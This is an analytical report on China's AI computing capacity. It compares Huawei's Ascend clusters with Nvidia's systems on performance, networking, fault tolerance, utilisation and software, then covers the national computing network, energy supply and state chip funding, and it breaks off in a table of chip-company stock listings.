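Nvidia scheduled its next rack, which uses Rubin chips, for the second half of 2026. The company claims 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, so the gap in electricity use is likely to grow.

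Xu made a much more flattering comparison in 2025, between the full 8,192-chip Atlas 950, which fills 160 cabinets, and Nvidia's planned Rubin system, which fills one. He said the Atlas would have 6.7 times the computing power. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super* puts the 160 Huawei cabinets at 16 exaFLOPS using four-bit numbers, and five of the Nvidia cabinets at 18.

TechNode reported in September 2026 that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use. But at a press roundtable that month, Xu said that systems with the 950DT, the version for training, were still in testing and that volume supply would begin around the end of the year, according to a Chinese transcript, *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026).

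### Connecting the cabinets

Inside an NVL72, any chip can send data to any other at 900 gigabytes a second, even when all 72 are sending at once. Between racks, the rate drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip, so Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack. Xu told the roundtable that Huawei's links between cabinets reach 800 gigabytes a second, compared with 200 for Nvidia. He appears to be counting both directions, which would make his Nvidia figure consistent with Epoch AI's.

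Huawei uses one protocol, UnifiedBus, both within and between cabinets. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip design arm HiSilicon, said at the roundtable that passing data from one part of this network to the other takes about 150 nanoseconds. In systems with two protocols, such as Nvidia's, he said, converting between them takes at least a microsecond.

A network of thousands of chips can't give every pair a full-speed connection. Huawei arranges the chips in layers, with 64 to a cabinet, 16 cabinets to a group and, in the largest design, eight groups to a system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while traffic between distant ones shares links that may be congested. Each chip can send data into the network at the headline rate of one terabyte a second, but less may reach a distant chip. Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the measurements needed to judge how much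 does.

Connecting chips over longer distances also uses more power. Copper cables carry a lot of data cheaply but, according to Xu, can connect two cabinets at most, so Huawei uses optical links, which need modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Huawei's next system, with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, would have needed 40,000 standard modules, or nearly ten per chip. Huawei says that replacing them with 5,500 units placed close to the processors saves more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 130 watts per chip, or nearly a tenth of what an Atlas 950 cabinet uses per chip.

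Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026) says that Huawei is also deploying and testing a far larger cluster of 256,000 chips, more than twice the 100,000 mentioned in the communications sector plan. At the Atlas 950's rate of power use, this cluster would need about 400 megawatts, while about 55,000 B300s would match its peak speed using roughly 110 megawatts.

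The cluster would also use 80% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so much of it has probably not been built yet. Liao said the size suits models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters, which he expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to attempt within two years.

### Faults

In most large training runs the chips work in step, so one failed chip, cable or cooling pump can stop all of them. The software then has to reload the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since then.

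If a chip, together with its share of the surrounding equipment, fails once every five years on average, a system of 1,024 chips would have a failure about every 43 hours. A cluster of 10,000 would have one about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 256,000 about every ten minutes. The 55,000 Nvidia chips needed to match the peak speed of that largest cluster would run for about 48 minutes between failures. Even if Huawei's chips are as reliable as Nvidia's, a cluster that needs more of them will stop more often.

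If each failure takes up 25 minutes in repeated work and restarting, the 10,000-chip cluster loses nearly a tenth of its time, and the 256,000-chip cluster would make almost no progress. A builder at that larger scale has to save copies of the work in progress much more often, keep spare chips running and let the rest of the cluster continue working when one part fails.

Optical links are a particular worry because they fail more often than copper. Xu says Huawei has made its optical links 100 times more reliable, partly by finding a fault and switching to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, too quickly for the training software to detect. For the 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system, Huawei gives an availability of 99.8%, or about 18 hours of downtime a year. A cluster of 256,000 chips would contain more than 60 such systems, and if they failed independently, at least one would be down about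 12% of the time.

### How much of the peak speed a training run uses

Engineers measure the result of all this waiting as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the calculations the model strictly requires. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, uses a definition equivalent to:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (number of chips × peak operations per second)

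Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,024-chip Atlas 950 could in theory train the 70-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 million tokens a second and get through 15 trillion tokens in five months. At a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30%, it would process about 356,000 tokens a second and take 16 months.

MFU is a stricter measure than the "utilisation" on an operator's screen, which often shows only whether a chip is busy. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip waiting for its memory can look busy while its MFU falls.

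*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives typical sizes for some of the losses. On 64 chips, exchanging parameters and their adjustments causes a loss of about 10–15%. Developers also divide a model's layers among groups of chips that work like an assembly line. With four groups, the chips sit idle 15–25% of the time while the line fills and empties. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning a job to randomly scattered machines can make it two to three times slower. The handbook recommends aiming for an MFU above 40%.

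Published results for large models are often lower. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from Huawei's researchers, reports 30.0% on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% during steady training on Nvidia's much newer B300. Counting the slow warm-up after each restart lowers that to 18%, a loss of about a seventh of the run's useful speed.

MFU depends on the model and on how long engineers have spent tuning the software, so a higher MFU does not show that Huawei's chips are better. A slow processor is also easier to keep busy. The 950DT has more than twice the B300's memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic throughput, so its circuits should spend less time waiting for data.

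Papers also count operations differently. *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which is about 2% of the total for its model. *ForgeTrain* (2026) includes this step, which makes up 26.5% of the operations in its smallest Ascend model.

The B300's peak speed is 4.6 times that of the Ascend 950DT. If the 950DT matched Huawei's 30% utilization and the B300 managed only 21%, the ratio would fall to about 3.2. If the B300 instead reached the recommended 40%, the ratio would rise to about 6. No independent measurement of the 950DT in a large training run is available to narrow this range.

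### Moving software from CUDA to CANN

Part of the difference in useful speed comes from software. Most AI code was written for CUDA, the platform Nvidia has developed since 2007 for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Few developers write for either directly. They mostly use PyTorch, a free toolkit. A PyTorch program specifies an operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and the software underneath selects a routine, or "kernel", that carries it out on the chip.

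*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a study of running models on Ascend chips, describes how the pieces fit together. An add-on called torch_npu matches PyTorch's operations to kernels in CANN, while another part of CANN handles communication between chips. A simple program may need only a few changes. A developer with a large model has more to do:

- Rewrite any kernels that the developer's own engineers made for Nvidia chips. Ascend processors have separate units for multiplying tables and for simpler arithmetic, so a direct translation may run slowly.
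- Replace the communication software and divide the model differently, because the network has a different shape.
- Check that the results agree. Small differences in rounding can build up over weeks and ruin a training run.
- Repeat some of this when either the model or the vendor's software changes.

Even running a finished model can take a lot of work. vLLM, a popular program for serving models to many users, needs a separate Ascend version that replaces substantial parts of the original. The study found that this version has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that these vary by release. A company might therefore be able to run a new model on Nvidia hardware the day it comes out, but have to wait for the Ascend version to support it.

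Huawei has tried to make the switch easier. In 2025 Xu promised to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of the year and to open the interfaces to the rest, so that outside programmers could find and fix problems. The Ascend 950 also supports a programming style closer to the one CUDA developers know, and can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces.

AI could also reduce the labour. *ForgeTrain* describes training software that AI agents wrote for both Nvidia's H100 and Ascend chips. But the models trained on Ascend chips had only 130 million and 1 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence of how the software would perform on thousands of chips.

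Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese chipmakers have their own software tools, so developers who switch to Huawei's Ascend chips would still have to adapt their code for the others. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at Moore Threads, argues in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that adapting to each vendor costs developers too much. She wants one set of code to work on all domestic hardware. That would help smaller chipmakers most, because developers already have a good reason to support Huawei, the largest.

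### What the Plan's software goals would require

Box 8 of the Plan calls for a *gao keyong* basic software stack, the set of programs between an application and the chip. *Gao keyong* reads naturally as "highly usable", but Chinese engineers also use it for "high availability", meaning that a system rarely stops. AI developers need both. Their PyTorch programs would have to run without major rewriting, give the same results and use a good share of the chip's speed. A training run on thousands of chips would also have to continue for weeks despite faults.

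Chapter 12 calls for coordinated innovation across *mo xin yun yong*, which Paul Triolo, in the same forum as Schaefer, translates as "model-chip-cloud-application". The people who design models, make chips, run data centres and use the results would adapt to one another. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes how Huawei's researchers simulated many possible versions of the model before training and chose a size and shape that suited Ascend chips. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that its V3.1 model used a number format intended for the next generation of Chinese chips.

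Coordination of this kind is easier inside one company than between rivals. Epoch AI thinks it could still develop across the industry, because Chinese AI companies are short of computing power and often publish their models' designs. Huawei would learn from their demands where CANN is weak, as Nvidia has learned about its own software from American laboratories. But Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, so some of the most useful potential testers of CANN are working on other software.

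### What Chinese chips have trained, and what they only run

Running a model is much easier than training it. A fault during training can stop thousands of chips, whereas one that occurs while running a finished model may interrupt only some answers. An announcement that a model "supports" Ascend usually means only that the finished model runs on Ascend chips.

The best evidence of large-scale training on domestic chips comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a conventional model with 135 billion parameters, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion. Huawei's researchers say the larger model performs about as well as DeepSeek's R1 and was trained entirely on Ascend chips. This shows that the chips can train a large model, at least one at the level of early 2025. But Huawei's researchers could get help from the engineers who wrote CANN and designed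 the chips.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that outsiders have a harder time. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, but inference on Ascend went much better. Xu says Huawei's teams worked from January to the end of April 2025 to get DeepSeek's models running well enough on the 910B and 910C, while Huawei's cloud service handled a surge of users.

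Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, has a stronger reason to persist, because the United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025. A year later it released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. That is a success for an outside developer, but the model has only about 16 billion parameters. Zhipu released a much larger language model, GLM-5, in February 2026, and described adapting the finished model to chips from seven Chinese companies. This is evidence of inference on domestic chips, but it doesn't show which chips were used for training.

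| Developer and model | Use of Chinese chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE | Training on about 6,000 Ascends | Completed, at 30.0% utilisation |
| DeepSeek, R2 | Training on Ascend | Failed; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Inference on Ascend 910B and 910C | In service on Huawei's cloud in 2025 |
| Zhipu, GLM-Image | Training on Ascend | Completed, for a fairly small model |
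| Zhipu, GLM-5 | Inference on chips from seven Chinese companies | Adapted by its release in February 2026 |

The newest hardware is only starting to reach customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) cluster, the first to use the 950DT, began operating in a southern Chinese city in November. The cluster serves foreign customers, and Huawei's overseas service launched commercially on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The launch is a little surprising because Xu had said in September that Huawei could not meet demand at home and had no plans for a broad expansion abroad.

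Xu also said that Chinese AI companies had tested the 950DT for training with very good results, and that they would train many models on it from 2027. He expects supply to be the main limit. The DeepSeek failure is a reason to withhold judgement until a company other than Huawei completes a training run on the chip and, preferably, publishes its utilisation and the number of interruptions.

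## The national computing network and its electricity supply

With new AI chips in short supply, Chinese planners also want to make fuller use of the chips already installed. The national computing network would help by sending jobs to data centres with spare capacity. In People's Daily, Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, compares the network to the power grid, which lets plants with spare output sell electricity to places that are short of it. Computing jobs are harder to move than electricity, however, because software written for one AI chip may not run on another and a job's data have to travel with it.

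China does not yet have a unified national computing network. The National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC, backs a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory, while the industry ministry has a separate one called the China Computing Platform. Telecom operators, provinces and supercomputing centres run their own. *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) on how to join them up, describes them as a patchwork of local networks, some serving an industry and others a region.

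### One job, step by step

Suppose the car-parts company wants to adjust its AI assistant using ten years of its own maintenance records, and needs 64 AI chips for three days.

A data centre has to register its chips in a format that other systems can read before anyone can offer them to a user. CGTN's *China unveils plan for unified computing power network* (2025) reports that the industry ministry set 2026 as the deadline for common standards and identifiers. Ten provinces had connected their local platforms to the ministry's by August 2025, according to Zhu's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (2025), and Xinhua put the number at 31 in September 2026. Individual sites are also joining. China Services Info's *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026) describes one that a district government developed with China Mobile.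 It has about 2.2 exaFLOPS of capacity, including some that belongs to other owners.

Monitoring, the next step, operates on the largest scale. According to Yicai (2026), the Pengcheng platform tracked 1,450 exaFLOPS by late August 2026, about two-thirds of the national total for June. Its share was 72% at the end of March, according to CGTN. The platform added capacity over that period, but companies installed chips faster than it connected them.

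The car-parts company could then shop for chips in the ministry's online marketplace, where more than 200 suppliers list over 2,000 products. It could also use the National Supercomputing Internet, which links more than 30 centres and already has small customers, including a commercial weather forecaster in Beijing. The network's main site, in Zhengzhou, began trial operation in February 2026 with 30,000 Chinese-made AI chips and later doubled that number, according to China Services Info's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster*. By September, People's Daily was describing a 100,000-chip system there.

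A scheduler has to match each computing job to suitable hardware. The choice depends on the task's urgency, budget and chip requirements, according to Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*). Cloud companies and telecom operators routinely do this within their own systems. China Mobile's Hubei branch, for instance, has 42 computing nodes in operation or under construction and also takes in idle capacity from other owners.

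Scheduling across facilities with different owners is much less developed. At the end of 2025 the national test platform monitored 1,129 facilities but could schedule only 110 exaFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was 7% of the country's AI computing power. More than 20 scheduling organisations joined the platform in August 2026, so the figure has probably risen, but Xinhua's September account of the ministry's platform lists integrated scheduling as unfinished. Shanghai has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that the city has more than 120 exaFLOPS, of which the municipal platform manages nearly 20.

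Once the company has its chips, it has to send them the data. Two terabytes of text records would take about four and a half hours to send over a line carrying one gigabit a second, a small delay for a three-day job. A petabyte of video from inspection cameras would take three months over the same line, or nine days over one ten times as fast. The price of fast lines matters as much as whether they are available, and it has fallen. Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells computing power, told China Securities Journal (2026) that leasing a long-distance connection could once cost more than 1 million yuan a year and now costs 200,000 to 300,000.

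Finally, the company pays for the computing time it used. This is simple with a single supplier, and many already offer it, but it gets harder when one operator's scheduler sends a customer's work to another operator's chips. Zhang Huawei told People's Daily that China still has to work out whether there should be a single scheduling body and how to divide the income. Suppliers also need a common unit to sell. An Ascend 910C and an H200 do different amounts of work in an hour, so a price per chip-hour is a poor basis for comparison.

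### East Data, West Computing

The East Data, West Computing programme began in early 2022. *From scale to strength* (Sun, 2026) lists its eight hubs as Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou, Chengdu-Chongqing, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, planners steer construction to ten data-centre clusters. They have since added three areas for coordinating computing with electricity supply.

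The eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing power in March 2026. That shows concentration but not a move west, because three of the hubs cover the country's richest coastal regions. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is better evidence of a move west. Lian (廉, 2026) puts the city's computing power at 125 exaFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, which is nominally about as much AI computing power as Shanghai's.

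Training suits remote sites because it requires little data transfer to or from the site. The developer sends the data once, the chips exchange results inside the building for weeks, and the finished model comes back as a file. Storing rarely used records and rendering film also require little outside data transfer. People's Daily cites a studio in the Greater Bay Area that renders its animated comics in Guizhou.

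The argument for keeping other work near cities is that distance adds delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to cover 2,000 kilometres and return. Operators have come fairly close to the minimum delay possible over these distances. By the end of 2025 they had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and every province could reach the hubs within 20 milliseconds, according to People's Daily. On China Mobile's Hubei network, the delay is 1 millisecond within a city and 10 milliseconds from Wuhan to the hubs.

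Remote surgery, Wang and Wu's example, may need the 1-millisecond connection, as may a machine that rejects faulty parts on a fast production line. An extra 20 milliseconds adds only 0.3% to the factory engineer's seven-second answer.

Zhu Keli, an economist interviewed by CCTV (2026), would put long training jobs in western hubs, fast inference in eastern cities and real-time work at small sites close to users. This is a reasonable outline, but much inference could also go west. Even with faster cables, a company may still prefer a nearby site for commercial or legal reasons, such as letting its engineers visit or keeping confidential data within the province.

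### What the national totals count

The latest official figure, reported by Xinhua, puts China's AI computing power at 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. Economic Daily's *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026) gives rack numbers for the same month.

| Date | AI computing power, exaFLOPS | Standard racks in use, millions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,053 | 12.5 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 13.7 |
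| March 2026 | 1,882 | – |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 15.6 |

The government specifies that the March and June figures measure 16-bit calculations. The December total of 1,590 exaFLOPS, the baseline for the communications sector plan's 2030 target, almost certainly uses the same measure. Reaching the target of 9,800 exaFLOPS would therefore take the equivalent of about 8 million more H200s, the higher of the two estimates given earlier. Capacity would have to grow about 40% a year from June 2026, far slower than the recent pace.

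These totals appear to add up the chips' peak speeds, so an idle or badly connected chip counts as much as a busy one. They cover only AI computing, whereas the rack figures also include ordinary servers. A standard rack is a unit of 2.5 kilowatts of equipment, so 15.6 million racks amount to about 39 gigawatts. A cabinet of AI chips that draws 100 kilowatts would count as 40 standard racks.

The reported total rose by 537 exaFLOPS in the last three months of 2025. This is equivalent to about 540,000 H200s, and more than 60% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Part of the increase may be due to different counting methods, since the September figure came from the industry ministry and the December figure from the National Data Administration.

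### What fuller use would be worth

The useful work a set of chips does equals the number of chips times their speed times the share of time they are in use. Raising that share from 30% to 50% increases the work by 67%, the same gain as adding 67% more chips and keeping utilisation at 30%.

The 30% is only an illustration, because the official totals don't include average utilisation. Utilisation here means the share of time that a chip has a job, not how efficiently a training run uses it. The table applies the same improvement to all of China's AI chips, to those the national platform monitors, and to those it could schedule at the end of 2025.

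| Chips affected | Computing power, exaFLOPS | Extra work at 50% use, exaFLOPS | New H200s needed for the same gain at 30% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All installed, June 2026 | 2,185 | 437 | 1.5 million |
| Monitored, August 2026 | 1,450 | 290 | 980,000 |
| Schedulable, end of 2025 | 110 | 22 | 74,000 |

The gain in the first row would equal more than a year and a half of Huawei's output, while the gain in the last row equals about a month of it. The total gain could exceed the last row's figure, because large cloud companies can improve utilisation inside their own data centres without the national network. The network's own contribution depends on how quickly its schedulable capacity grows.

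Moving work to idle chips also depends on whether those chips can run it. A company whose training software was written for Nvidia chips may find only Ascend chips free, and adapting the software could take longer than waiting for Nvidia chips. This is less of a problem for popular models that are already trained, because a supplier can prepare a version for each type of chip in advance and sell the model's output instead of chip time. Customers then do not need to know which chip they are using. Inference is therefore a more promising kind of work to move than training.

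Combining two half-empty sites for one large training run is harder. Fang argues that fast links let a model developer buy computing from his company and another and use both together. That works for separate jobs, but in a normal training run the sites would have to exchange adjustments to all the parameters after every step. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the adjustments total 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and take 11 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. Ten thousand H200s could do the calculations for a typical step of 4 million tokens in about half a second. Developers can exchange results less often, but they risk a worse model.

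Local interests are another kind of obstacle. A city that paid for a data centre to attract AI companies gains little if its scheduler sends those companies' work to Inner Mongolia. Data centre owners may also be reluctant to show competitors and officials how much of their capacity is unused. The ministry can require platforms to connect, but suppliers still decide how much capacity to offer and at what price.

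### How many data centres are idle

The evidence on idle data centres is patchy, and much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found large differences in how heavily customers used AI data centres, and singled out those led by local governments or state investors. It gives a plausible reason for these differences. Training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, with more than an exaFLOPS of computing power. A site with a tenth of an exaFLOPS can train small models or run finished ones, but cannot serve a company that needs a large cluster.

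This helps explain how China can have a shortage of computing power and idle chips at the same time. Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong, told China Securities Journal that the company has never had quite enough computing power. Its capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy the processors it wanted. A small city data centre with older chips would not have met that need.

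Some operators report large improvements. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at the Henan subsidiary of Sugon, which is involved in the Zhengzhou site, says in Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) that moving work between centres and away from peak hours raised use across the network from under 50% to full load. Huanqiu (环球网) reports that use of centres on the National Supercomputing Internet rose by an average of 40% in 2024. This could mean a relative increase (for example, from 30% to 42%) or an increase of 40 percentage points (from 30% to 70%). Much of that work was scientific computing, not AI. Neither report gives enough detail to separate the effect of scheduling from that of rising demand.

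At the other extreme, the Weiqiao Guoke data centre reports utilisation close to 100%. According to Economic Daily, it trains industrial models, runs them in production and supports research on new materials. The site seems to be full because its owners knew what work it would do, and the network seems to have contributed little.

Electricity use gives a rough indication of how heavily China's data centres were used. The 13.7 million racks in service at the end of 2025 could draw about 34 gigawatts, before cooling. Data centres consumed 170 terawatt-hours that year, an average of just over 19 gigawatts including cooling. Even allowing for racks that entered service late in the year, the equipment ran well below its rated power. This suggests that there was spare capacity somewhere in the system, but it cannot give a utilisation rate for AI chips, because operators normally leave a margin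 and the figures also cover ordinary servers.

### Scarce chips, local building and public cloud

Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that US export controls are pushing Beijing towards policies that get more out of existing hardware. She finds this aim in the Plan's national network, its tighter control over where local governments build, and its support for public cloud services.

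Her reading fits the hardware shortage, but the effort began before the shortage did. The 2021 plan already included central dispatch of computing power, and East Data, West Computing started several months before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. Officials then had other reasons to avoid waste, such as energy use and local debt. The controls have made the policy more valuable, since an operator can no longer simply buy better chips to make up for using its existing ones badly.

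The government is also still expanding the network quickly. Guo Mingjun, who heads the computing economy division at the NDRC's State Information Center, expects it to bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment during the Plan. Planners therefore want efficiency as well as more construction, so it is important to control where new sites are built. On 11 September 2026 the State Council called for a "reasonable layout" and orderly construction, according to Xinhua. Zhu Keli suggests officials could enforce this through project approval, energy reviews and continuous monitoring of how much customers use each site.

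The monitoring platform may be useful even if national scheduling develops slowly. An official who can see that a city's existing data centre is 20% full has a good reason to reject the city's application for another. But local governments want the investment and may report inflated figures, so the platform has to collect its data directly from the machines.

The argument for public cloud is that sharing chips among many customers leaves fewer of them idle. For example, ten hospitals might each need ten chips at their busiest hour but only three on average. If each buys its own, they need 100 chips and use them 30% of the time. If their busy hours fall at different times, they might manage with 60 shared chips, used 50% of the time. A cloud company can also afford specialists to keep the system running.

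Schaefer cites CAICT data that put China's "cloud utilization rate" at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. She links the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies, which by default keep computing on their own premises. The figures therefore concern how far organisations have adopted cloud services, though she does not specify whether they measure the share of organisations, spending or computing tasks. They do not measure how busy servers are, so they do not show that Chinese chips sit idle 72% of the time.

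Moving these organisations to the cloud will take more than spare capacity. A hospital or ministry may keep its own servers because it is responsible for the data on them. Mei Danowski of the research firm Natto Thoughts, writing in the same forum, notes that the Plan also adds security assessments for cloud services. These could reassure cautious customers but also delay their move.

### Wind, solar and the demand from data centres

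Data centres used 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 1.6% of China's electricity consumption. Demand at the eight hubs has grown by about 39.5% a year over the past three years, according to People's Daily. Under a scenario of explosive growth in AI, data centres would use more than 700 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 5.3% of the national total, according to a forecast cited by the credit rating agency Dagong International (大公国际). Demand would have to rise by about a third every year to reach that level.

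China is well placed to meet growth on this scale. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, writing in DigiChina, counts 315 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025 and about 950 gigawatts over five years. The 2025 additions would generate about 360 terawatt-hours a year at an average output of 13% of capacity, which is typical for solar panels. That is twice what all data centres used in 2025, though homes, factories and electric cars also draw on this supply.

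Electricity is often generated in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Wind and solar farms wasted more of their potential output in 2025 than in 2024, and Dagong puts the unused share in 2025 at 5.7% for wind and 5.2% for solar. The National People's Congress text of the Plan proposes moving more electricity from west to east, by raising transmission capacity to at least 420 gigawatts, and moving demand closer to supply, by planning data centres alongside renewable power. Fibre is much cheaper to lay than a high-voltage line, so moving the computing makes sense when delay does not matter.

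New data centres in the national hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. They can buy it through the grid or connect directly to a wind or solar farm, and the State Council wants more of these direct connections. At a site in Huailai, between Beijing and the wind farms of Zhangjiakou, the operator increases its computing when renewable power is plentiful and uses storage to adjust the load when output drops.

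This flexibility conflicts with the effort to keep chips busy. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, an Ascend 950DT that lasts five years costs about 46 cents an hour. Including its share of the cabinet and cooling, it uses about 1.9 kilowatts, which costs 11 cents an hour at an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. For each hour an operator stops the chip because the wind has dropped, it saves 11 cents of electricity but wastes 46 cents of hardware. Operators of most AI data centres will therefore want power around the clock, which requires batteries, hydropower or coal to cover gaps in supply.

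Yang, Zhao and Liu (2026), three CAICT researchers, identify institutional mismatches as well as those of place and time. Different authorities plan data centres and power lines, and the two take different lengths of time to build. Wallace objects to the energy policy itself. He thinks the Plan continues a pattern in which clean power meets new demand but does little to replace coal. Even if a data centre does run on solar power, coal stations can keep running elsewhere.

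### How far cheap power makes up for less efficient chips

Huawei's Atlas 950 uses nearly four times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB300 for the same peak speed. On the assumptions above, an Ascend 950DT costs about $985 a year to power, while Nvidia hardware doing the same computation would cost about $265. The difference of around $720 a year is less than 4% of the Ascend's purchase price, even before any local discounts for domestic chips. At Chinese power prices, this inefficiency adds to an operator's costs but seldom determines which chips it chooses. Dagong says electricity makes up 60–70% of a data centre's operating costs, but such figures normally exclude the purchase of the chips.

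National electricity demand would be larger, though still manageable. If China met the whole increase to 9,800 exaFLOPS with systems as efficient as the Atlas 950 and ran them constantly at full power, they would draw about 32 gigawatts, including cooling. They would use 276 terawatt-hours a year, compared with about 74 for systems as efficient as the GB300. The extra 200 terawatt-hours are little more than half of what a year's new solar panels could generate. This estimate is deliberately high because later chips should be more efficient and few data centres run at full power all year.

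Supplying enough power will be harder at particular sites than across the country as a whole. Using four times the power for the same work requires bigger substations and more cooling, which may take years to build. More electricity also cannot make up for a shortage of chips. The increase to 9,800 exaFLOPS would take about 17 million chips as fast as the Ascend 950DT, or 3.4 million a year for five years. Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips of all types in 2026, so faster designs, other Chinese suppliers and imports would have to make up the difference.

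## Funding, public procurement and limits on foreign chips

The government funds chipmakers to increase the supply of domestic chips. It tries to secure demand for these chips by favouring them in public purchasing and limiting chip imports.

### The Big Fund and its smaller companions

The central government invests in chips mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies instead of giving them grants, so it can later sell the shares and reinvest the money. It consists of three funds. The third, set up in May 2024, is slightly larger than the first two combined. The Finance Ministry provided 17% of the third fund's capital, and six state-owned banks provided one-third.

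| Fund | Set up | Capital, billion yuan | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund I | 2014 | 139 | Finance Ministry, China Development Bank |
| Big Fund II | 2019 | 204 | Finance Ministry, China Development Bank, local governments |
| Big Fund III | 2024 | 344 | Finance Ministry, state-owned banks |
| Changzhi Hanhai | June 2026 | 3.9 | CXMT, Dongguan Trust, a Shanghai government fund |
| China Life's chip fund | July 2026 (planned) | 5 | China Life |

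In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Cao (2026), in *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*, reports that SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion) to the Big Fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49% stake in its Beijing subsidiary. A consultant quoted in the article says the purchase was meant to ease SMIC's shortage of capacity. But SMIC already controlled the subsidiary's factory and paid in shares, so the deal itself brought in no cash or machines. It gave SMIC all of the factory's profits and the Big Fund shares that are easier to sell.

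The two newest funds in the table are examples of what Beijing calls "patient capital", money whose owners will wait years for a return. Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, reports that the state-owned insurer would supply 4.999 billion of its fund's 5 billion yuan. Changzhi Hanhai has more backers. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*, a CXMT subsidiary holds 30%, the Shanghai government fund 20%, an Alibaba affiliate 10.2% and the equipment maker AMEC 7.7%. This gives a memory maker, one of its potential suppliers and a large buyer of AI chips a stake in the same projects. The two funds' combined capital is less than 3% of Big Fund III's.

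### Bank loans and stock market listings

Banks have far more to lend than the funds have to invest. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and in March 2026 some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%, as Paul Triolo writes in DigiChina. That January, the central bank expanded a facility that gives banks low-cost funding for technology loans from 800 billion to 1.2 trillion yuan. These totals cover all technology, so only part of the money goes to chips. Loans also suit companies with steady sales and factories to pledge as collateral better than young chip designers that are losing money.

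The stock market is more useful to the designers. The National Development and Reform Commission's annual report to the legislature, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026), reports that in 2025 the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, added a "growth tier" for firms that are not yet profitable. That year the government also opened a "technology board" in the bond market and started a national venture capital fund with three regional funds under it. The National People's Congress text of the Plan promises more support of this kind, including a national fund for mergers.

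Four designers of AI chips went public within five weeks.

| Company | Exchange | First day of trading | Amount raised | First-day rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai | 5 December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan | 425% |
| MetaX | Shanghai | 17 December 2025 | 4.2 billion yuan | 693% |
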